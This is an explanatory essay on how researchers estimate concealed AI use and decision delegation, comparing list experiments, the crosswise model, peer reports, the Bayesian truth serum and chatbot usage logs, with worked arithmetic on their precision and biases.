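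A simpler version uses a coin. People who get heads answer the question truthfully, and people who get tails say yes regardless. If 20 out of 100 people say no, they must come from the roughly 50 who got heads, so about 30 of those 50 (60%) have done the thing in question. But this asks innocent people who get tails to say yes to something shameful, and some refuse.

The crosswise model requires neither a spinner nor a forced confession. A manager reads two statements, such as "I let an AI tool make my last decision" and "My mother was born in January, February or March". She reports only whether her answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. Neither response implies guilt, so a manager who wants to look innocent has no obvious safe choice.

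The estimator is the same as Warner's, (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1), but λ is now the share who answer "same" and p is the known share of people with the harmless trait, here about 0.25. If 10% of managers delegated, a quarter of them and three-quarters of the rest would answer "same", or 70% in all. Putting 0.70 and 0.25 into the formula returns 10%.

A single answer still reveals a little. In this example, 30% of managers answer "different", and a quarter of them delegated, compared with a tenth of all managers. Anyone who knows a manager's answer to the harmless question can work out the sensitive one. An employer has its staff's birthdays on file, so a workplace survey should ask about somebody else's. Höglinger and Jann (2018) used the birthday of the respondent's mother or father in *More is not always better*.

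### The cost in precision

All of these designs protect people by adding noise, so the researcher needs a larger sample. For a list experiment with n people in each group and a standard deviation of s in the counts, the standard error is s × √(2/n). Four unrelated statements that are each true of half the respondents give s = 1. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about ±1.3 points if 10% said yes.

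The crosswise model gives a more precise estimate from the same number of respondents. Its standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / |2p − 1|, which shrinks as p moves away from one half. The table assumes that 10% of people have delegated and that everyone follows the instructions.

| Design | Margin of error with 2,000 people | People needed for ±1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±1.3 points | 2,000 |
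| Crosswise, p = 1/6 | ±2.8 points | about 9,000 |
| Crosswise, p = 1/4 | ±4.0 points | about 19,000 |
| List, standard deviation 1 | ±8.8 points | about 89,000 |

Researchers can gain some precision by giving up some privacy. If one in six people have the harmless trait in the crosswise model, instead of one in four, the margin of error falls from ±4.0 to ±2.8 points, but the chance that someone who answers "different" has delegated rises from 25% to 36%. In a list experiment, researchers can reduce noise by choosing harmless statements so that the number true of each manager is easy to predict. If exactly two were true of every manager, the harmless statements would add no noise, but an answer of "three" would reveal that the manager had delegated.

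Jaworski and Zieliński (2024), in *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model*, worked out this trade-off for a variant in which people add to or subtract from a harmless number. They required that, for at least 95% of respondents, the answer imply no more than a 50% chance that the person has the sensitive trait. Under that requirement, a confidence interval averaging six percentage points wide takes about 6,000 respondents for a trait that up to 20% of people have.

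Few employers are large enough to run such a survey alone. If all 300 managers in a firm take part, a list estimate has a margin of error of about ±23 percentage points. Tracking change is also difficult. If a researcher surveys 2,000 people each year, the margin of error on the difference between two years is about ±12 points, so she could easily miss a rise in delegation from 10% to 20%.

### Careless answers

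Some people don't follow the instructions, and a larger sample doesn't correct for their answers. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which 2% to 19% of respondents admitted to answering crosswise questions at random.

Even a few respondents who answer at random can inflate the estimate. Suppose 10% of managers delegated, p is 0.25, and one respondent in ten picks "same" or "different" at random. The careful respondents say "same" 70% of the time and the random ones 50% of the time, so the overall share is 68%. The formula then gives an estimate of 14% instead of the true 10%.

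If a share γ of people answer at random, the estimate moves from the true prevalence π toward 50% by γ × (0.5 − π), so rarer behaviors are exaggerated more. With the same 10% of random answers, a true prevalence of 1% would be estimated at 5.9%. If no manager had ever delegated anything, the estimate would still be 5%.

Random answers can also inflate the estimate from a list experiment. Random picks from 0 to 4 average 2, while random picks from 0 to 5 average 2.5. Among people who answer at random, the two groups therefore differ by half a point, as if half of these people had delegated. One remedy is to add a fifth statement that is true of nobody to the shorter list, so that both lists are the same length.

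### Students who cheat with AI

Much of the evidence on hidden AI use from these designs comes from universities. Nguyen and Goto ran an early list experiment at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, 2024). They split 1,386 undergraduates into three groups. Every group saw four harmless statements, such as having earned a top mark or planning to take a summer course. The second group's list also included having cheated on an assignment or test with ChatGPT, and the third group's included intending to do so.

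Students in the first group averaged 1.821 true statements and those in the second averaged 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When Nguyen and Goto asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

The 95% interval for the list estimate runs from about 10% to 37%, and the interval for the gap between the two methods barely excludes zero. Careless answers probably explain some but not all of the gap. If 9.6% were the true share, about a third of the students would have had to pick a number at random to produce the list result.

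For intentions to cheat, the list and the direct question gave nearly the same results, 21.6% and 22.5%. Students may have hidden only what the university could punish. Under Vietnamese rules, first-time cheats fail the subject and repeat offenders face expulsion, but planning to cheat breaks no rule. Managers, too, may talk more freely about what they would let a chatbot decide than about what they have let it decide.

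Estimates for smaller groups show how noisy the method is. Among women in their first two years, the estimated share who had cheated was −10%, because those given the longer list reported fewer true statements on average than those given the shorter one. The estimate for women in later years was 33%, and Nguyen and Goto concluded that women cheat more as their studies progress. At least ten points of that 43-point difference are noise, because the true share can't be below zero.

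Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, surveyed British students from a paid panel in August 2024 and found nearly the same gap. When asked directly, 8.9% admitted cheating, while the list method gave an estimate of 21.9%. The interval around the list estimate is again wide, from 9% to 35%. To avoid exposing anyone for whom all seven statements were true, Newton offered "0 or 7" as a single answer and counted it as 0. Both groups could therefore score only from 0 to 6, so people who picked a number at random averaged the same in each group. Their answers pulled the estimate down instead of up, so random picking cannot explain the gap.

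The pilot study revealed a different misunderstanding. One practice list had a single true statement, the fifth, and many people entered that statement's number, 5, instead of the number of true statements, 1.

In a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues used an indirect method to ask about AI cheating in a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for UC Berkeley, at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of the students used AI, so this is roughly 6% of all students.

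The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov points out that frequent use may lead to cheating, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more. The two figures also suggest that cheating is concentrated among certain students. If daily users had 30 times as many sessions as monthly users, and every session were equally likely to involve cheating, about 89% of daily users (1 − 0.93^30) would have cheated, far more than the survey found.

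Chirikov calls the estimates conservative, because students still had to recognize that they had broken the rules. The estimates are also old. The data come from spring 2024, and Chirikov says the survey already feels like something "from a past life". The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* mentions a more recent survey in which 29.9% of Princeton students admitted to cheating on at least one exam or assignment, most of it with AI. The questions and universities differ, so the two surveys can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but a two-year-old estimate from a careful design may be less accurate today than a new one from a crude design.

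### Tests against known behavior

Most researchers who evaluate these methods compare them with a direct question and prefer whichever gives the higher estimate of the embarrassing behavior. The Vietnamese and British list experiments do well by that standard. But an estimate can also be higher because people who didn't engage in the behavior gave wrong answers, and researchers can distinguish these errors from real cases only if they know what each person did.

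Höglinger and Jann set up such a study in late 2013. They recruited 6,505 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. Some players privately predicted the roll of an online die, then reported whether they had been right. Only one in six would be right by luck, so if 42% claim to have won, about 25% of the players have cheated. Other players won by rolling a six, and the software recorded every roll. Höglinger and Jann then asked the players whether they had reported honestly, using a direct question for some, a crosswise question for others, and one of two kinds of randomized response for the rest.

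In the prediction game, about 25% of players cheated. The direct question and both kinds of randomized response gave estimates below 5%, while the crosswise model gave a little over 15%. A researcher who knew only the overall cheating rate would have concluded that the crosswise model was clearly the most accurate.

But the crosswise model detected only about 30% of the cheats and counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Cheats contributed about 7.5 points to the estimate (30% of the 25% who cheated) and honest players about 8 points (10.7% of the other 75%), so more than half of the estimate came from honest players. In the game with recorded rolls, where only 5% cheated, the direct question gave the correct share and the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 points.

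Random answering would explain this. Honest players had not cheated, so if about 21% of them had picked an answer at random, the false-positive rate would be 10.7%. The randomized-response versions had few false positives, but they detected barely more than the 10% of cheats who confessed when asked directly. In the second game, the version that told some people to say yes and others to say no regardless of the truth gave a slightly negative estimate, a sign that many players had ignored the instructions.

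List experiments have had fewer tests of this kind. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two that compared individual answers with the truth, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. One was about tax evasion by Ugandan firms. About 85% of evaders denied it when asked directly, so the list had plenty of room to improve on the direct question. But false reports made up about 18% of all reported evasion with the list and 5% with the direct question. The other was about voter turnout, and respondents seem to have given a plausible number without really counting.

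Distrust is another obstacle. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, more than 79% of people said they fully understood randomized response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them anonymous. Elaborate protection can also make a question seem more dangerous. For example, a manager who has never worried about using a chatbot may start to worry if she has to spin a spinner before answering a question about it.

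Some evidence favors the crosswise model. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) surveyed 1,946 students about a sensitive traffic behavior and told some of them to make themselves look good. Those instructions badly distorted answers to the direct question but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. This shows that the crosswise answers were hard to fake, but not that they were accurate, since the instructions wouldn't have changed random answers either.

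Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tested that objection by comparing traits that people want to hide with traits they want to claim, and rare traits with common ones. Random answers pull every estimate toward 50%, while candor raises estimates of embarrassing traits and lowers those of flattering ones, so the two should leave different patterns. According to Sayed and colleagues, random answering had only a minor effect. Carelessness probably varies a great deal between surveys, and university students may read instructions more patiently than people who do online tasks for pay.

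### Correcting for random answers

If a researcher knows the share γ of people who answered a crosswise question at random, she can remove their effect:

corrected share = (estimated share − γ/2) / (1 − γ)

With an estimate of 14% and γ at 10%, this returns the true 10%. But if her estimate of γ is wrong, the corrected figure will be wrong too. If she puts γ at 5%, the result is 12.1%, and if she puts it at 20%, the result is 5%.

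Sayed and colleagues estimated γ in four surveys of elite athletes about doping by adding a crosswise question whose right answer the researchers knew. In this question, they replaced the sensitive statement with "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", which was true of everyone. Half of those who answer at random will get such a question wrong, so γ should be twice the error rate. But some athletes didn't know they had a license, because their sports associations had arranged it for them, so the researchers needed a more complicated calculation. They also gave less weight to people who had finished implausibly fast.

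Another correction dealt with people who always answered "different", perhaps because it seemed safer. The harmless statement had a one-in-five chance of being true for half the athletes and a four-in-five chance for the other half. If everyone follows the instructions, the share answering "different" in one half should equal the share answering "same" in the other. People who always answer "different" push the first share above the second. Random answers leave the two shares equal, so this check can't detect them.

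Together, the corrections lowered the doping estimates by 25% to 36% in three of the surveys, for instance from 37.4% to 28.0%. In the fourth, the estimate fell by 67%, from 16.6% to 5.5%, with an interval extending to zero. The lower figures are more plausible, but they are unproven because nobody knows how many of these athletes had doped.

A survey of managers could include a similar check. Sayed and colleagues suggest showing respondents a picture and asking whether it is an airplane. An embarrassing statement that is true of nobody would more closely match the real question. Newton's survey tested attention with a list of five AI tools that don't exist, and a researcher could ask managers whether they had let an invented chatbot make their last decision. Any estimate above zero from the crosswise formula would then be error.

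### Where these designs are worth using

Researchers seem to have used these designs to study AI use far more among students than among employees, whom they usually ask directly. The Ugandan tax study shows that firms will answer list questions but can misunderstand them.

Whether a hidden-answer design would help depends on why people misreport. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish fear of material harm, fear of other people's judgment, and reluctance to admit something to oneself. Hiding answers protects a manager who fears for her job or reputation, but it doesn't correct the answer of a manager who tells herself that she made the decision when the AI did.

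The choice between a list experiment and a direct question also depends on how many people are likely to lie. With 2,000 people and a true prevalence of 10%, a perfectly answered list experiment has a smaller typical error only if the direct question understates delegation by more than about 4.4 percentage points, which means about 44% of those who delegated would have to deny it. With 20,000 people, the threshold falls to about 1.4 points.

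The crosswise model needs fewer people but is more vulnerable to careless answers. Suppose 10% of managers delegated, and half of them would deny it when asked directly. A direct question would then give 5%, and a crosswise question with 10% random answers would give 14%, so the two estimates would be wrong by similar amounts. It makes sense to ask a random part of the sample directly and compare the two results, but they are not firm limits on the true rate, because false positives can raise the crosswise estimate and people who still lie can lower it.

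These designs are best suited to a survey of several thousand managers from many firms, about a decision they remember and have good reason to hide. The invitation should come from outside the firm. The Vietnamese students were invited through the same schools that could punish them for cheating, which probably made them less likely to trust the survey. A practice question and a check for random answers are also worth including, though they add about a minute.

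Even then, the result is a share of people, and converting it to a share of decisions makes it much less precise. In the earlier example of 100 managers, weighting the answers by number of decisions leaves about as much information as 29 equally weighted answers. The same weighting would widen the margin of error of a 2,000-person list experiment from about ±9 percentage points to about ±16.

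## Asking people about their colleagues

A manager who won't admit that she let a chatbot choose between two candidates may readily say that other managers do it. Researchers who study embarrassing behavior have long asked people about their friends or colleagues and treated the answers as a clue to what the respondents do themselves. This method needs no spinner or other randomizing device, and it can also reveal things that an approver doesn't know about herself. The personnel director may not realize that she signs each shortlist within a minute, but her assistant may have noticed.

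The method assumes that people can see what others do. Bursztyn and colleagues add that it works best when the respondent knows the group well and its members are fairly alike, and they say there is little evidence that it works. In elections, though, asking people how their social circles would vote gave more accurate forecasts than asking how they themselves would vote. That result may not carry over to AI use, because friends talk about elections, while a manager can use a chatbot without telling anyone.

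### Sixty percent and ninety percent

The best-known use of peer reports to study AI is *Underreporting of AI use*, which Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They surveyed 338 of the university's undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI, while the figure for their peers was about 90%. The students also thought others used it more often. In the 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, and the median answer about others was four to five days.

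Ling and her colleagues then showed these results to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most cited shame, writing that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were lazy or couldn't do the coursework on your own. One mentioned the fear of expulsion. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap and that surveys therefore underestimate AI use. Imas puts the true figure "closer to 90%", but acknowledges that the team had no record of what students did.

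The second survey is weaker evidence than it looks because the 98 students were explaining why other people had answered as they did. Their explanations are also peer reports, so they depend on the same assumption.

The wording of the question also makes the 90% hard to interpret. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, 90% of the students said they believed that "the average student on campus" used AI. Imas similarly describes asking about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does, and every well-informed respondent should say so. Even respondents with partial knowledge would produce a large gap. Suppose each student correctly observed 39 randomly chosen classmates and reported whether most of them used AI. With a true share of 60%, about 90% would answer yes, even though nobody had lied or misjudged anyone. The answers about days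 per week are harder to explain this way.

Even if the question were perfectly worded, the survey could not establish what share of students use AI. Its two figures, 60% for students' own use and 90% for their peers' use, fit each of the following cases equally well. If 90% of students use AI, the peer figure is right and a third of the users denied using it. If 75% use it, a fifth of the users denied it and the peer figure is 15 points too high. If 60% use it, everyone told the truth about their own use and the peer figure is 30 points too high.

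### What students see of one another

Ling and her colleagues mention a rival explanation, that students overestimate AI use because so much of it is visible. Students hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops. One respondent thought only a few students relied on AI for coursework and that these few led others "to assume most are using it".

Research on student drinking supports this explanation. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a nationwide American study in which 71% of students overestimated how much their peers drank, and another in which students guessed about double what their peers reported. Most such studies compare guesses with self-reports, which may be too low. But according to *Drinking Over the Lifespan*, a review of research on college-age drinkers, students also overestimate their peers' drinking when their guesses are compared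 with objective evidence.

People seem to be better at judging the behavior of people they know. *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults* describes a study in which 108 students accurately judged how much the friends they had named drank, but overestimated how much other people in their residence hall drank. A survey about AI should therefore ask about "the three colleagues you work with most" rather than "the average employee".

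AI use is easier to hide than a hangover, though. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, such as by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable revealing it in some settings, such as among close friends or where others were already using AI openly. Students therefore see an unrepresentative sample of their classmates' AI use. Imas does see ChatGPT open all over his own classroom, but says he has "no idea what they're using it for". A colleague who notices a chatbot on the manager's screen likewise can't tell whether she is delegating anything to it.

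The gap might also arise because people fail to notice their own use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants simple tasks that they could do alone or with a chatbot. Participants used AI for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose it for 33%. On five tasks, including simple arithmetic and a question about the trolley problem, an average of 2.3% of people predicted that they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those doing the tasks used it. The study compared predictions with behavior on trivial tasks, so it doesn't show how much people forget about their use of AI in real work. But it suggests that some of the Chicago students who said no may have been mistaken rather than ashamed.

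### Teachers and students guess about each other

The Chicago survey was about use. *Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring delegation, with a survey of 113 teachers and 123 students at German universities. For each of six tasks (researching information, searching the literature, writing, coding, translating and making visuals), participants moved a slider between "100% me" and "100% AI" to show who contributed more to the result. Then they guessed the other group's answers. Accurate guesses earned money, which students kept and teachers gave to a charity of their choice.

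Students put AI's contribution about 16 points higher than teachers did. Both groups overestimated the other, and their guesses about AI's contribution were off by an average of 26 points out of 100. Their guesses about how often the others used AI were off by about one point on a five-point scale. Albers and colleagues had expected teachers to guess better because they deal with so many students, but found no evidence that they did.

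Albers and colleagues counted guesses that were too high and too low alike, so the 26 points don't measure how much people overestimated. If the right answer is 50, and half the participants guess 24 and the other half 76, the average miss is 26 points even though the average guess is right. The students' guesses about teachers resembled their answers about themselves, which would make the guesses only about 16 points too high on average.

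The study also judged accuracy against self-reports, so if teachers and students both understated what they leave to AI, some of the apparent overestimates were correct. Participants earned a bonus for matching what the others had reported, so those who suspected the others of understating had a reason to guess low, but they still guessed high. A large AI contribution isn't always delegation, since a student can let AI write 80% of a text and still decide everything it argues.

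### Why executives seemed to guess too low

In companies, the error appears to go the other way. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* reports that executives thought 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. McKinsey surveyed 118 American executives and 3,002 employees in October and November 2024.

But the executives seem to have been asked when employees would use AI this heavily, not what percentage already did. The chart description in McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace* shows that they chose from a list of timeframes. Four percent, or about five people, chose "already", and 56% chose one to five years. An executive who knew that 13% of employees were heavy users could reasonably have answered "not yet", since 87% weren't. Comparing the 4% with the 13% therefore can't show that executives underestimated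 employees' AI use.

This may explain much of the change of sign. When people answer yes or no about a typical member of a group, the share who say yes will overstate any majority and understate any minority. Most of the Chicago students used AI, while only a small minority of employees were heavy users, so answers from well-informed respondents would have overstated use among the students and understated heavy use among the employees.

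Some of the difference is probably real. Executives read finished reports and rarely see how their staff produced them. Parents are in a similar position. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* describes a poll in which 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots. A larger share of teenagers said they did, but more than a quarter of the parents were unsure. Not seeing the work can't be the only reason, though, because the German teachers don't watch their students work either, and they guessed too high.

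People's opinion of the behavior may matter more. *Finding the Right Balance*, a study of heavy drinking among students, notes that people tend to overestimate others' risky behavior and underestimate their healthy behavior. A teacher who regards AI use as cheating may suspect it everywhere, while an executive who wants more of it may worry that staff are slow to adopt it. Imas expects the gap between people's answers about themselves and about others to reverse where employers encourage AI, because workers there would exaggerate their own use. The error can also change direction within one group. First-year psychology students in *Socializing social sampling models* underestimated how many hours their peers studied early in the year and overestimated it later. So researchers shouldn't apply a correction factor from one survey to another.

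### Counting the people one knows

Epidemiologists have a more careful way to use what people know about others, called the network scale-up method. They ask each respondent how many people they know who do a certain thing, then divide by the total number of people the respondent knows, rather than asking for an impression of a whole group. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) reviews its use in estimating the numbers of drug users, sex workers and children hospitalized for choking.

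Suppose 200 managers each know 20 other managers, which makes 4,000 acquaintances. Together they report that 240 of these acquaintances have let an AI tool settle a hiring decision. The estimate is 240 / 4,000, or 6%. It doesn't matter if several respondents know the same person, because that person then appears several times in both numbers.

Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate this number by asking about groups of known size. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) gives the example "How many widowers do you know?" In a company of 5,000 people with 250 in its legal department, someone who knows two people in that department probably knows about 40 colleagues. An estimate from one group is very rough, so researchers ask about many groups.

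The main weakness is again that people can't see all of the delegation around them. If managers know about only a quarter of the delegation among their acquaintances, the true share in the example is 6% / 0.25, or 24%. To estimate the fraction they know about, a researcher could ask managers who admit to delegating how many of their colleagues know about it. But managers who are open with a researcher are probably more open with colleagues too, so this would overstate how visible delegation is, and the corrected share would still be too low.

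Nobody seems to have applied the method to AI use. It would suit behavior that people hide from their boss but discuss with colleagues, and it would largely miss a manager who has told no one about using AI.

### Paying for truthful answers

Another refinement is to reward honesty even though nobody can check the answers. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was 25%. The score for an answer is

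score = log(actual share / predicted share)

With logarithms to base 2, that answer earns 1 point. If the average prediction had been 75%, it would have cost about 0.6 points. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions.)

The method relies on people treating their own behavior as evidence about others. A manager who delegates will expect more delegation than a manager who doesn't, so she will think the average prediction is too low. She should therefore expect a better score for answering "yes", because the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy as long as everyone else is honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the method also needs many respondents, because it compares predictions with the share of people who gave each answer.

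The condition that everyone else is honest matters a lot here. Suppose students predicted that 90% would say yes, but only 60% did. "No" would then be surprisingly common, at 40% against a predicted 10%, and would earn 2 points, while "yes" would lose about 0.6. The rule would reward people for giving the answer suspected of being false.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes one study in which the method removed bias for only one of the goods tested and another in which it worked better than a solemn oath. The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, describes Australian research in which 2.5 times as many students admitted to submitting ghostwritten assignments when they had an incentive to tell the truth. No study of AI use seems to have tried the truth serum. Albers and colleagues collected both kinds of answer it needs,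 but they paid only for accurate predictions.

### When a peer figure is an upper bound

It is tempting to treat people's answers about themselves as a lower limit and their answers about colleagues as an upper one. Let T be the true share who delegate, v the share of delegators whose colleagues know about it, and f the share of everyone else whom colleagues wrongly suspect. The peer figure is then

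P = vT + f(1 − T)

This is an upper bound only if colleagues wrongly suspect at least as many people as they miss, that is, if f(1 − T) is at least (1 − v)T. When delegation is rare, a low rate of false suspicion is enough. With T at 10% and v at 25%, colleagues need to suspect only about 8% of the people who don't delegate, but if T rises to 40%, they would have to suspect half of them.

The peer figure can therefore overstate delegation at first and understate it as it spreads. If v stays at 25% and f at 10%, a 30-point rise in true delegation, from 10% to 40%, raises the peer figure by only 4.5 points, from 11.5% to 16%.

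For AI use among the Chicago students, 90% is probably a safe upper limit, if only because the true figure can't be much higher. For delegated decisions, a researcher would first need to know v and f. She could estimate them in a small group of volunteers who let her compare their colleagues' answers with records of what the volunteers had asked a chatbot and what they then decided.

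## Reading usage logs

AI companies automatically record what people ask their chatbots. Even if a manager would never tell a researcher or a colleague that she let a chatbot choose between two job finalists, the AI company's logs still contain her question. Usage logs therefore largely avoid social desirability bias. But they don't show what the user decided, and hardly anyone outside these companies can read them.

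### Who holds the logs

The company that runs a chatbot has the fullest record of what people typed. But it usually doesn't know a user's job, whether a question was for work, or what the user did with the answer, so it has to guess from the text. OpenAI, for example, uses automated classification to estimate how much ChatGPT use is work-related. It publishes regional figures only where its privacy thresholds allow.

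Employers know who their staff are and what they decided. A Microsoft notice about changes in July 2026 lists the usage reports administrators can see for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and for Copilot's chat and agent features. Reports like these track how much staff use a tool. An employer that also kept the text of conversations could match the manager's question with the offer letter she signed, which the AI company can't do.

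Users can donate their usage histories to researchers, who can then ask them what happened next. But people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer, so donated histories probably understate undisclosed delegation.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Much of what outsiders know about conversations with Claude comes from Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The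 researcher receives only the descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves.

Only the multiple-choice questions are suitable for measuring prevalence. The tool puts each conversation in a single cluster, although about 10% cover several topics. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to use clusters to find out what a category contains and multiple-choice answers to measure its size.

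In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with the tool. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

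This arrangement protects the researchers' conclusions better than it protects their data. The researchers can't read the conversations, so they can't check whether Claude answered their questions correctly. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters.

### What the Stanford study counted

Oxford studied how people feel when they use Claude, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to measuring delegation. It had Claude rate the stakes of the task in 249,834 conversations, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake would do. Claude rated 44% of the tasks "consequential" and another 12% "high-stakes".

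About 37% of all Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, although Anthropic's summary puts the share at over half. The higher figure, 56%, leaves out the 34% of conversations with no actionable task, and 56% of the remaining 66% is about 37%. Answers to a separate yes-or-no question support this reading, since 7.8% of all conversations were classed as high-stakes, which is almost exactly 12% of 66%.

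"Delegating" also has a looser meaning here than letting Claude decide. The researchers' instructions give a client email that needs careful wording as an example of a consequential task, so a person who wrote the email herself and asked Claude to check the tone would count. The manager might not count, because she only asked a question and got a name, and the instructions treat a plain question and answer "with no deliverable" as having no task.

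Another question was how much control the person kept. In 72% of conversations the answer was "human leads, AI assists", and in 18% Claude worked alone or with minimal input. These figures reflect who did the work more than who made the decision. Claude worked with little or no input in 59% of conversations about making slide decks and 53% of those about converting documents, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. A person can request a slide deck with one instruction but has to keep describing a sore knee. That person may then do whatever Claude recommends, and the conversation can still count as human-led. The 18% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how often people leave decisions to Claude.

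Shao and colleagues also found that the share of people who seemed to use Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. But people also reworked the output less often for high-stakes tasks than for consequential ones (52% against 60%), and more often just asked Claude to explain it (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. People may instead have asked for explanations because they meant to decide for themselves, and the transcripts can't show which interpretation is right.

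### A scale for handing over decisions

*Who's in Charge?* measured something closer to delegation. Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. One scale covers actions and decisions that involve the user's values. At the mild level, users ask for advice but keep their authority. At the moderate level, they regularly hand over significant individual decisions, and at the severe level they hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives.

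The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them were severe on the action scale. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate cases were more common. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 13,172 conversations that were moderate or severe on the action scale, about 0.9% of the sample. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

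The manager's question about two finalists would probably rate as mild or lower, because a single question doesn't establish a pattern. The study counts conversations in which people habitually give up their judgment, so its low rates don't show that people seldom delegate individual decisions. It also treats each conversation separately, so if a user opened a new chat every morning and let Claude settle one matter, the results could show 365 unconnected mild conversations in a year.

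### Logs of agents

AI agents can take actions such as running code or sending messages. When an agent asks for permission before acting, the log records the person's response, though a click may not reflect a considered decision.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupt it more often over that period, up from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the log doesn't show how closely they watched the other 91% of turns.

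Users who do get permission requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, because careful readers would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling. In the same interface, they object far more often to proposals about what to do than to requests to run a command.

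A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans have by default used an automated check in place of most requests, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. A rise in automatic approval after August may show only that people kept the default. The US Census Bureau's figures on AI use similarly jumped when it changed its question.

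Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to counting decisions. A classifier listed every meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it.

The user's overall share of decisions depends on how many of each kind the classifier lists. If it lists 5 decisions about what to do and 20 about how to do it, the user makes 7.5 of the 25, or 30%. If those numbers are reversed, the user makes 15, or 60%. It is also unclear who decided when Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes". The study probably understates Claude's share because it left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial part of all use.

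Many companies build their own agents on Claude through its API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. In these agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because it checked Claude's answers and found that some indicated human involvement where there was none. However, a person may review the results later in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see.

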